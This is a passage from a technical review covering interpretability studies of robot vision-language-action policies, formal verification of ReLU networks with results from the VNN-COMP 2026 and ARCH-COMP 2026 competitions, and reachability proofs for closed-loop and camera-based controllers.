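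For OpenVLA, the researchers fitted the autoencoder on nine tasks, and the new recordings included a tenth task and eight unfamiliar starting arrangements. Many names passed, but none did when the researchers applied the same rule to single units, random directions or an autoencoder fitted to an untrained copy of OpenVLA.

Of the robot studies discussed here, this is the most direct test of whether an explanation holds in new conditions. The conditions were only moderately new, though, because the tenth task came from the same group of simulated tasks as the other nine. A name could also pass if the feature fired in just 5% of the moments the name described, so when such a feature is inactive, that is weak evidence that what it stands for is absent.

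Ahmed and colleagues then held individual features at a high level while OpenVLA attempted the unfamiliar task. For 12 of 14 movement features, the arm moved in the named direction in at least 92% of steps, compared with at most 25% without the intervention. π0.5 responded just as reliably, but its arm moved in the opposite direction. Holding its feature for movement along +*x* at a high level reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. The feature's name correctly described when it was active but was a wrong guide to the effect of strengthening it.

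The researchers also recorded a real Franka arm placing a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot. In five attempts set aside for testing, the labels for 24 features still applied, covering 11 facts about the state of the robot and its task. The researchers did not try steering the real arm. A language model given only the feature record identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 failed OpenVLA runs and in 3 of 8 failures on the stove task. The features were more useful for raising an alarm during a run than for explaining what had gone wrong.

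### Replaying one task in another scene

Steering a single feature can't show whether a policy is directing the robot to the soup can or to the place where the can stood in training, because the can was always in that place in the training data. Grant and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by recording a policy's activations during task A and writing them into the same policy while it ran in the scene for task B. If the activations encoded "pick up the can", the robot should look for a can in the new scene.

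Instead, π0.5 followed the path from task A 99.6% of the time over 1,968 simulated episodes. The figure was 96.4% for OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, and 99.8% for X-VLA, but only 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA. These percentages leave out steps at which the movement resembled both tasks about equally, which made up 60% of X-VLA's steps. Random activations of the same size made π0.5 fail far more often than usual but did not steer it towards task A.

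On a real UR10e arm running π0.5, the recorded activations made the arm carry out the recorded task instead of the one in its instruction in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position, the arm reached for the old position in all 50 trials, where it picked up the wrong block or closed its gripper on nothing.

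Grant and colleagues conclude that vision-language-action models (VLAs) learn movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace, and that this is why the models fail when objects move. Their experiment is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. In π0.5, they overwrote the activations in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers at every step, which comes close to copying the recorded commands. Without the intervention, the policy reached for the object in its new position. They also acknowledge that the inserted activations were unlike those that occur naturally in the new scene.

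Still, they used their explanation to make predictions that others can check. Policies should fail when objects are moved from their training positions, and more varied training data should make policies depend less on fixed positions. The first prediction was not a forecast, because other researchers had already reported such failures. Cutting the number of demonstrations to a tenth did not change how strongly the recorded activations took over, so the number seems to matter less than the variety.

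### What the features leave out

An autoencoder never reproduces the activations perfectly. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this error matters by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction while the robot performed LIBERO tasks in simulation.

| Layer replaced | Variation reproduced | Normal success rate | Success rate with reconstruction |
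|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.3% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 95.9% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

In layer 16, the missing 0.1% was enough to stop OpenVLA from completing any task. In failed attempts, the robot typically came to a near standstill and stayed there. Jin and colleagues attribute the failures to how OpenVLA issues commands. It picks each of seven numbers from 256 fixed values, so a small error can make it choose a different value, and these errors build up as the robot moves. π0.5 instead outputs continuous movements, which small errors change only slightly. The share of the activations that an explanation accounts for is therefore a poor guide to how much of the behaviour it explains.

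They also tested whether they could identify the features that matter. In OpenVLA, they chose features whose activity changed at key moments such as a grasp. Setting one of these to zero reduced the success rate from 68% to 49% on average, while doing the same to randomly chosen features had almost no effect. Removing any one feature from π0.5's backbone made little difference, but removing one of the selected features from its action expert usually reduced the success rate to almost zero.

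Strengthening a feature sometimes changed how the robot did a task without making it fail. Strengthening one feature in the action expert made the robot lift a bowl 6 centimetres higher, and all 30 trials still succeeded. The researchers had chosen that feature at random as a control, so their method for finding important features had not predicted its effect.

Researchers asked a real robot arm running π0.5 to approach either red or yellow poker chips. Changing the strength of certain features in the network affected how close the arm came to the requested chips, but did not reliably control which colour it approached.

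### Turning an explanation into a proof

A plausible explanation of how a network works can be wrong or incomplete. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) checks explanations strictly, by using them to prove how accurate a network is. The networks were small transformers, the attention-based type behind language models, and their task was to output the largest of several numbers.

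A network meant to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 has 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Running it on all of them proves exactly how often it is right. Knowing how the network works can make the proof much shorter. If it pays the most attention to the largest number and then copies it, part of the proof can check, for each of the 64² = 4,096 pairs of numbers, that the larger one gets enough extra attention.

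*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. A program takes in the network's parameters and the explanation, and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. It has to use the worst case for anything the explanation doesn't cover, so a poor explanation gives a low guarantee or requires a long proof. The method can therefore be used to grade explanations as well as to prove things about networks.

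Gross and colleagues found early evidence that understanding a network better leads to shorter proofs. But their transformers had only one layer, with attention and no ReLUs, and the researchers could do little to shorten the part of the proof about what the network outputs once attention has picked a number. The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern, because the proof must assume the worst about each one and these assumptions compound. The researchers suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases instead of the worst case.

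*Evaluating Explanations* lists follow-up work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). Extending this work to a robot policy would be a very large step, since π0.5's action expert alone has 18 layers. The guarantee also applies only to a stated collection of inputs, which is easy to list when each input is four numbers but not when each is a camera image.

### Do explanations carry over better than test scores?

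The argument for reading a network's internals is that a correct account of a mechanism applies wherever the network uses that mechanism, while test scores cover only the situations someone has tried. If Grant and colleagues are right about fixed positions, their explanation covers every object that someone might move. Swann and colleagues hope that a policy's mix of general and memorized features could show how well it generalizes, without anyone running the robot. So far the measured difference is small, with a median generality score of about 0.18 to 0.19 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.21 with a method designed to preserve general abilities.

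An explanation that misses a small part of the activations can miss something the robot needs, as happened with OpenVLA. Explanations also tend to get worse on data unlike the data used to build them. The autoencoder that Ahmed and colleagues fitted to π0.5's action expert left 19.3% of the variation unexplained for familiar arrangements of objects and 24.6% for new ones. Jin and colleagues raise a more basic doubt, which is that a policy can complete its tasks without forming clean, general concepts. In that case, there may be no simple explanation to find.

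Research teams that study language models have different goals for interpretability. In late 2025, the home page of Anthropic's interpretability research, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, said of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally" and that the team's goal was to change this. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes a shift to a more pragmatic approach in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Nanda's team now favours problems that let it test its methods on today's models.

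An alarm based on internal features can be useful even if nobody fully understands the network, because it only has to detect trouble when it occurs. Predicting what a robot will do in a home it has never entered is harder. None of these robot studies compared predictions based on internal features with predictions based on test scores. That comparison would require writing down what a policy will do in a set of new rooms before the robot enters them.

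## How a verifier proves something about a network, and why the cost grows

A verifier can prove something about a network without anyone understanding how the network works. It passes ranges of numbers through the layers instead of single numbers. If the final range contains only allowed outputs, the network will give an allowed output for every input in the starting range.

With two ReLUs, this is easy to do by hand:

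*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

Suppose *x* lies between −1 and 1, and the requirement is *y* ≤ 1.5. This network computes the distance between *x* and zero, so *y* never exceeds 1 and the requirement holds. But a verifier has to work from the weights alone.

### Intervals, splits and straight lines

The method that needs the least computation is interval propagation, which calculates lower and upper bounds for each unit in turn. Since *x* lies between −1 and 1, so does −*x*, and each ReLU outputs a number between 0 and 1. Their sum, *y*, therefore lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5.

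The range from 0 to 2 is an over-approximation, meaning it contains every possible output but also some impossible ones. For *y* to be 2, both ReLUs would have to output 1, which would require *x* to be 1 and −1 at the same time. Interval propagation still includes 2 because it does not track that both ReLUs depend on the same *x*.

The verifier can fix this by splitting the range at zero. When *x* is between 0 and 1, the second ReLU outputs 0, and *y* is between 0 and 1. When *x* is between −1 and 0, the first ReLU outputs 0, and *y* is again between 0 and 1. The two halves cover every *x*, so *y* is at most 1 and the proof succeeds.

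Another remedy is to use straight lines in place of fixed numbers. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(*x*) never rises above the line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), and the second ReLU has a mirror-image line:

ReLU(*x*) ≤ (*x* + 1)/2

ReLU(−*x*) ≤ (1 − *x*)/2

Adding the two lines makes *x* cancel out and leaves *y* ≤ 1, which proves the requirement without a split.

### The same methods in a larger network

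In a larger network, the verifier calculates the upper limit of a weighted sum by using the highest value of each input that has a positive weight and the lowest value of each input that has a negative weight. Computing such intervals takes only a little more computation than running the network. But the intervals tend to widen from layer to layer, because the calculation combines extreme input values that may never occur together.

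The method with straight lines is linear relaxation, and CROWN is a widely used version of it. Only undecided ReLUs need relaxing, meaning those whose input *z* can be either negative or positive. If *z* lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, then

*αz* ≤ ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*)

where *α* can be any number from 0 to 1. To find an upper bound on the output, CROWN starts at the last layer and works backwards. It replaces an undecided ReLU with its upper line if the ReLU pushes the output up, and with its lower line if it pushes the output down. In the end, only a weighted sum of the network's inputs is left, and the maximum of that is easy to find.

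The choice of *α* can decide whether a proof succeeds. Suppose the requirement for the small network is *y* ≥ −0.5. With *α* = 1 for the first ReLU and *α* = 0 for the second, the lower bound is *y* ≥ *x*, which can be as low as −1, so the proof fails. With the same *α* for both, *x* cancels out and the bound is *y* ≥ 0, which is exact, so the proof succeeds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a refinement called α-CROWN, which improves its bounds by gradient ascent, a step-by-step adjustment much like the one used in training.

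Even the best lines can give bounds that are too loose. A network that computes ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*) always outputs zero, but for *x* between −1 and 1, the lowest upper bound such lines can give is 0.5, because the verifier relaxes the two ReLUs separately. If the verifier splits the range at zero, the bound is zero in both halves.

Most leading verifiers therefore combine bounds with splits, in a procedure called branch and bound. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole problem. If they don't settle whether the property holds, it splits the problem in two and computes tighter bounds for each part. It drops every part where it has proved the property and keeps splitting the others. It can stop if it finds a counterexample.

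A split can either divide the range of an input or treat one ReLU as on in one part and off in the other. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the verifier PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks. Splitting on ReLUs must eventually lead to an answer for a ReLU network, because the network follows a single linear rule once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, but it may take far longer than anyone can wait.

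### How the work doubles

A larger network built from *n* copies of the small one shows how quickly the number of splits grows. Each copy has its own input between −1 and 1, and the larger network adds their outputs. The total must now be at most 1.5*n*.

Interval propagation gives an upper bound of 2*n*. Fixing the sign of one input lowers this bound by 1, so the verifier has to fix *n*/2 signs to bring the bound down to 1.5*n*. Each fixed sign doubles the number of cases, so the verifier has to check 2^(*n*/2) cases, which is 1,024 for 20 inputs and about 10^15 for 100.

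Linear relaxation proves the same requirement without any splits, because each copy contributes at most 1. A somewhat better bound can therefore avoid a huge number of cases. The analysis of ACAS Xu by Antal and colleagues took so long because it followed every split to the end, while branch and bound stops as soon as the bounds are good enough.

Katz and colleagues built a verifier, Reluplex, that avoids splits in another way. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output. At first it allows the two values to be inconsistent, then it corrects the inconsistencies one at a time, splitting on a ReLU only occasionally. Many ReLUs never needed a split, which shrank the search by a factor of ten or more. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove that some of the ACAS Xu networks always output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

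### Why no known method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also set out to prove that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP-complete means that a counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a method that quickly finds counterexamples in every network would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has a fast method.

One of these problems, 3-SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". The proof is a recipe, called a reduction, for turning any such list into a network. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of test networks built this way, with one ReLU for each clause and two for each variable. The following construction is the same size.

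Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true. The example clause becomes

*r* = ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*)

If the inputs are all 0 or 1, *r* is 1 when the clause fails (*a* and *b* are false and *c* is true) and 0 otherwise. The network's first output, *y*₁, is 1 minus the sum of *r* over all clauses, so it equals 1 only if every clause holds.

There is a loophole, because setting every input to 0.5 would also make every *r* zero. To close it, the network computes the following for each input *x*:

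ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(2*x* − 1)

This is zero when *x* is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output, *y*₂, is the sum of these numbers. The verifier must determine whether any input gives *y*₁ ≥ 1 and *y*₂ ≤ 0. Such an input exists exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies all the clauses.

According to *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), the original proof had flaws, but there was no reason to doubt the result. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof and showed that the problem remains just as hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three different values.

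NP-completeness describes the worst case, so it doesn't show whether the network in a particular robot is hard or easy to verify. Verifiers can handle even some networks made from 3-SAT problems. Ladner and colleagues describe such networks with up to 100 variables, and 100 variables can be set to true or false in about 10^30 ways. Four verifiers solved all 100 of these test problems, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds.

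### The 2026 competition

How far verifiers get on other networks has to be tested by experiment. The main evidence comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition whose organizers run all the verifiers on cloud computers of equal cost. Thirteen verifiers took part in 2026. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the limits for one set of problems normally add up to no more than six hours. A verifier earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and none if it runs out of time, and it loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

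The regular track had 3,373 problems in 24 sets that at least half of the participants had voted to include. An extended track had another 245 problems in six sets. α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, won both tracks and solved 94% of the problems in the regular one. The table shows its results on seven of the regular sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
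|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU (drone control) | 275 | 6 | 80 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 100% |
| Image generators with a distance estimator | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 95.2% |
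| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

Verifying ACAS Xu originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and a newcomer called Vibecheck each solved all 186 problems, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that uses CROWN bounds but never splits the problem, proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

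Some of the properties for VGGNet16 allow only a single pixel to change, while others allow small changes to every pixel. α,β-CROWN solved most of the 18 problems in under 15 seconds each, but the last three took more than 1,000 seconds each. Vibecheck solved 16, and PyRAT and another verifier, NeuralSAT, each solved 15.

The time limit was 100 seconds for the vision transformers, which are image classifiers built from attention layers. Each property is that the classification of one photograph stays the same if every colour value changes by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. This set excludes problems that a basic CROWN-like method could solve, so 61.5% is the success rate on the harder ones.

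An Australian verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of these problems, in about a second each. This is weak evidence that it proved them, because the designers had also removed problems for which a search found a counterexample. A program that always reported a proof would probably have scored just as well. Ladner and colleagues warn that this set may not expose false proofs. On other sets, ACT received ten penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples.

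### What makes a network hard to verify

Computing bounds takes more work for a larger network because it involves every parameter. The vision-language-action model OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as VGGNet16 and over 500,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Stored as 32-bit numbers, they would take up 28 gigabytes, more than the 24 gigabytes of memory on the graphics processor that most competitors used. The competition included no model of this kind.

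But in the table, the share of problems solved doesn't fall steadily as networks grow. α,β-CROWN solved every problem for lattice networks with up to 67 million parameters, though many of those parameters are zero. It failed on more than a third of the problems for vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters.

A major difference is the number of inputs. The lattice networks have two, so a verifier can cut each input's range into ten pieces and check 100 small squares. A vision transformer has 3,072, and cutting each range once would make 2^3,072 pieces. For images, verifiers must therefore rely on good bounds and on splitting ReLUs or other units. A single camera image for the robot policy π0.7 contains four times as many numbers as an input to VGGNet16.

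The width of the input range matters too. If *x* in the small network lies between 0.2 and 0.4, the first ReLU is on and the second is off throughout, and interval propagation gives the exact answer. As the range widens, more ReLUs become undecided and the bounds become looser. This may help explain why only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the drone-control properties. The networks have only 275 parameters, but the properties cover whole regions of the drone's possible states, not just the surroundings of a single input. The verifiers did well on another set of problems, which tests object recognition from a moving camera, but the camera moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre.

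The number of undecided ReLUs can differ even between networks that compute the same function. When *x* lies between 1 and 2, a network can pass it on unchanged with a single ReLU that is always on. It could also compute

1.5 + ReLU(*x* − 1.5) − ReLU(1.5 − *x*)

which gives the same result but has two undecided ReLUs. Researchers at George Mason University built a tool, Relusplitter, that makes networks harder to verify by adding undecided ReLUs in a similar spirit, without changing what the networks compute. Of the 120 problems in the set they made with it, α,β-CROWN solved all and SuperSimple solved 43%.

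Attention layers add a difficulty because they multiply quantities that all depend on the input. If *x* lies between −1 and 1, interval propagation puts *x* · *x* between −1 and 1 as well, although a square is never negative. Splitting helps, but less than it does with a ReLU, which becomes an exact straight line once it is fixed as on or off. A product is still curved in every piece, however small, so straight lines never fit it perfectly.

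Still, verifiers can handle some networks that use attention. Some of the image generators in the table are vision transformers with many more parameters than the small classifiers, but they have only five inputs, which the properties restrict to narrow ranges. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 problems in that set.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Engineers can also make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it. Ordinary training reduces the error on individual examples, while certified training computes bounds on the network's outputs over a small region around each example and reduces the worst error those bounds allow. This favours weights that keep the bounds tight.

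Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers in this way and tested each on 10,000 images. The table gives results for the four that Ladner and colleagues list under CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. "Proved accuracy" is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved that no permitted change alters the classification.

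| Permitted change per colour value | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Proved accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Guarantees against larger changes come with a large loss of accuracy. When the permitted change rises from 2/255 to 8/255, the standard network's accuracy on unaltered photographs drops by 26 percentage points. A robot with a similar trade-off would have a guarantee about small changes to its camera images but would do its job less well.

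The two networks trained for changes of 2/255 show that size can affect how much a verifier can prove about a network more than it affects how the network behaves. The wide network is slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs than the standard one, but its proved accuracy is lower. It may be no less robust, because the verifier ran out of time on more than twice as many images as it did for the standard one. If the property held in every undecided case, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%.

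### Rounding errors

Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of almost every calculation. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 16,777,216 from that result gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Two computers that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different outputs from the same network.

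Rounding makes no practical difference to the small network, where *y* is at most 1 and the limit is 1.5. But if a proof shows only that an output stays at least a ten-millionth below 1.5, rounding could push the real output over the limit.

Rounding has also caused trouble in the competition. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the conditions, so one verifier could prove a property while another submitted a counterexample to it, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to meet its conditions exactly. If the output meets its conditions only to within 0.0001, the verifier that submitted it still gets its points, but the organizers don't count the counterexample against verifiers that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since the program that checks the counterexamples also rounds its results.

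Some verifiers account for rounding, as PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor. Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding, instead of an idealized formula. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) presents a collection of test problems for this purpose, each a complete C program. The correct answers are known in advance, in some cases because the researchers tried every possible input. Since 2026 the collection has been part of the International Competition on Software Verification, where general-purpose program verifiers compete.

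### Errors in the verifier

A bug in a verifier can produce a false proof. In the regular track of the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT had 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples, 86 of them in a single set of problems, and even α,β-CROWN had one. To catch such errors, the competition includes problems with known answers, such as the 3-SAT networks, and a set with hidden counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss.

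Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. They describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that they created it mainly by giving instructions to an AI, which makes these tests more important. Vibecheck combines several established techniques, including CROWN-style bounds, with a branch-and-bound program for graphics processors that may be new.

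Vibecheck solved 3,108 problems in the regular track, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and had no wrong answers. These tests are good evidence that it works, but a bug that none of the 3,373 problems triggered could still produce a false proof for some other network.

It is safer if the verifier outputs its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. For the small network, the proof would have one part for each half of the range. If *x* is between 0 and 1, then *y* = *x*, so *y* > 1.5 would mean *x* > 1.5, which contradicts *x* ≤ 1. The other half works the same way. The checker only has to confirm that the parts cover the whole range and that each one ends in a contradiction.

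Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built this kind of independent checker for proofs produced by the verifier Marabou. The organizers of VNN-COMP hope to eventually require such proofs from every participant.

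## Proving what a robot will do over time and through a camera

A verifier can prove that a network never outputs a forbidden command for a stated range of inputs. But a robot runs its network over and over, and each command changes what its sensors measure next. A small turn is harmless once, but repeating it for three seconds can steer the robot into a wall. To rule that out, a proof has to cover many rounds of this loop. It therefore needs a mathematical model of the robot's body and surroundings, and of the camera images if the robot steers by camera.

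### Following a set of states around the loop

A state is the list of numbers that describes the robot at one moment, such as its position and speed. Reachability analysis starts from a set of states. Using the same kinds of bounds as for a single output, the verifier computes a set that contains every command the network could give in those states. It then applies the physical model, an equation for how a command changes the state, to get a set that contains every state the robot could be in one step later. The verifier repeats the process from this new set.

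A robot's reachable set at a given time is the set of states it could be in at that time. The verifier computes an over-approximation of this set for each step, which contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. If none of the computed sets overlaps with the forbidden states, the robot is safe for as many steps as the verifier has computed. If one does overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only unreachable states.

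Suppose a robot follows a line along the middle of a corridor. Its distance from the line is *x* metres, negative on the left and positive on the right, and the walls are at −2 and 2. In each step, the network outputs a sideways correction *u*:

*x*′ = *x* + *u*

*u* = −0.5*x*

Together these give *x*′ = 0.5*x*, so the robot halves its distance from the line in every step. Now suppose the verifier stores only the ranges of *x* and *u*. If *x* lies between −1 and 1, then *u* lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and their sum could be anything from −1.5 to 1.5. To reach 1.5, the robot would have to be a metre to the right of the line and correct to the right, which this network never does. The verifier includes that case because it treats *x* and *u* as independent, and the error multiplies:

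| Steps | True range of *x* | Range if *x* and *u* are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 |
| 3 | ±0.13 | ±3.38 |
| 4 | ±0.06 | ±5.06 |
| 5 | ±0.03 | ±7.59 |

From the second step on, the computed range includes the walls, and the proof fails for a robot that is in no danger.

Splitting the starting range delays the problem. With 16 equal pieces, the computed ranges together reach only about ±0.5 after five steps. But the range for each piece still grows by half each step, and by the ninth step the ranges include the walls again. Verifying each further step requires 1.5 times as many pieces. If the state has several numbers, the verifier may have to split the range of each one.

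The verifier does better if it tracks how *u* depends on *x*. It can write the starting range as *x* = *β*, where *β* is an unknown number between −1 and 1. The correction is then −0.5*β*, and the sum is *β* − 0.5*β* = 0.5*β*. After five steps the range is 0.03*β*, which matches the true range. A set written this way, as a centre plus fixed multiples of several shared unknowns, is called a zonotope. For each undecided ReLU, the verifier adds a new unknown to cover the error of its straight-line approximation, so with real networks the sets still become too large, but more slowly.

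*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how current tools do this. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved edges because they also allow products of the unknowns. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach represent the physical motion with Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that is guaranteed to contain the polynomial's error.

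### One check for all future steps

These methods compute one step after another, and the proof ends where the computation does. Certificate functions avoid this. For the corridor robot, take

*B*(*x*) = *x*² − 1

The function *B*(*x*) = *x*² − 1 is zero or negative everywhere the robot may start, and it is 3 at the walls. If *B*(*x*) is zero or negative, *x*² is at most 1, so one step later *B*(*x*′) = 0.25*x*² − 1 is at most −0.75. The robot can never leave the region where *B* is zero or negative, so it never reaches the walls. A function with these properties is called a barrier certificate. A Lyapunov function shows that a system settles down. Here *V*(*x*) = *x*² works, because it falls to a quarter of its value at each step.

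Manganaris and colleagues survey both kinds. The hard part is finding the function, so researchers sometimes train a second neural network to serve as the certificate. A verifier then has to prove the required properties for both networks over the whole region. The certificate depends on the equation *x*′ = *x* + *u* as much as the step-by-step proof does.

### What four tools could prove in 2026

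ARCH-COMP is an annual competition for programs that verify control systems, and one of its categories is for systems controlled by neural networks. Four tools took part in this category in 2026. The organizers kept all 12 benchmarks from the year before because several were still unsolved. The benchmarks include pendulums, a quadrotor, an aircraft that avoids collisions and a spacecraft that docks with another. Some have several variants, and only one tool, CORA, reported results for all of them.

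| Tool | Variants reported | Proved | Violation found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

One of immrax's results is unclear because the report's table lists a violation but its text describes a proof. Overall, the tools' results were essentially the same as in 2025, although JuliaReach was faster. For example, it took 14 minutes instead of 40 for one double pendulum.

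The networks are tiny compared with a household robot's. None has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. Even so, the tools were slow or failed when the starting ranges were wide or the loop ran for many rounds. Over 50 rounds, the quadrotor has to rise to a given height and stay there. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes, and JuliaReach succeeded only with starting ranges a hundredth as wide. In the cart-pole benchmark, a network has to balance a pole on a cart for ten seconds, updating its command every 0.02 seconds, for 500 rounds in total. Only CORA proved this, and only with the starting ranges cut to 40% of their width.

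No tool solved the docking problem, in which the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to the curved shape of that limit. In CORA's attempt, the simulated spacecraft behaved well, but the computed set of states it could reach grew uncontrollably.

In a benchmark where a small robot drives around an obstacle, the training method greatly affected how long verification took. The benchmark's designers trained two controllers with the same number of neurons, one in the ordinary way and the other on whole sets of inputs at once. The verification tool CORA needed 412 seconds for the first and 2.3 seconds for the second.

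### Five seconds of cruise control

All four tools verified the cruise-control benchmark, in 0.12 to 3.2 seconds. Its network has five layers of 20 neurons. It takes in the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car in front and the difference in speed, and outputs an acceleration. Both cars travel in a straight line. At the start, the car in front is 79 to 100 metres ahead and travelling at 32 to 32.2 metres per second, while the network's car is travelling at 30 to 30.2 metres per second.

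The car in front then starts to brake, with a commanded acceleration of −2 metres per second squared. For the next five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the network's car covers in 1.4 seconds. This limit is about 52 metres at first, so the network's car starts with at least 27 metres to spare.

The proof covers every starting situation within these ranges, but it doesn't apply if the car in front starts at 31 metres per second or brakes harder. It also covers only five seconds, and by the benchmark's equations the car in front is still travelling at about 23 metres per second, or 83 kilometres per hour, at the end of them. The equations include air drag but not bends, wet roads or a third car cutting in. The network also receives the distance as an exact number, whereas a real car has to work it out from a sensor.

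### A runway drawn from four numbers

If that sensor is a camera, nobody can write down an exact condition *P* for the possible images. Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, point out that the usual substitute, small changes to the pixels of one photograph, covers noise but misses changes such as different lighting or skid marks on a runway. (Guy Katz, the first author of *Reluplex*, is a different person.) The robot also takes a new photograph in every round of its control loop, so a proof about images close to one photograph covers little of what the robot will do.

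The researchers produced the images with the generator from a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN trains two networks against each other: a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from real ones. Once the generator is good enough, its output can feed straight into the controller. The generator and controller then form a single network whose inputs are the few numbers from which the generator produces an image, and a verifier can handle ranges of those numbers.

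The controller in this study steers a Cessna 208B along a runway at 5 metres per second, using a camera on the wing. The generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and two extra numbers with no fixed meaning, which stand for everything else that can vary, such as how much of a painted dash is in view. The training images came from a flight simulator, which rendered the view from 10,000 positions and headings along a 200-metre stretch of one runway.

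Katz and colleagues had to simplify the problem drastically to make the proof feasible. They reduced the original colour images from 200 by 360 pixels to 8 by 16 pixels in greyscale, according to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024). This cut each image from 216,000 numbers to 128. They also replaced the generator with a simpler ReLU network trained to imitate it.

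The researchers divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angles that the joined network could output across all values of the two extra numbers. The researchers then used the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could reach next.

The aircraft provably stays on the runway unless it starts near the edge and points outwards. If it starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error of less than 10 degrees, it gets close to the centreline within 16 seconds. After that, the computed set of states it could be in stops changing, so it stays close to the centreline from then on.

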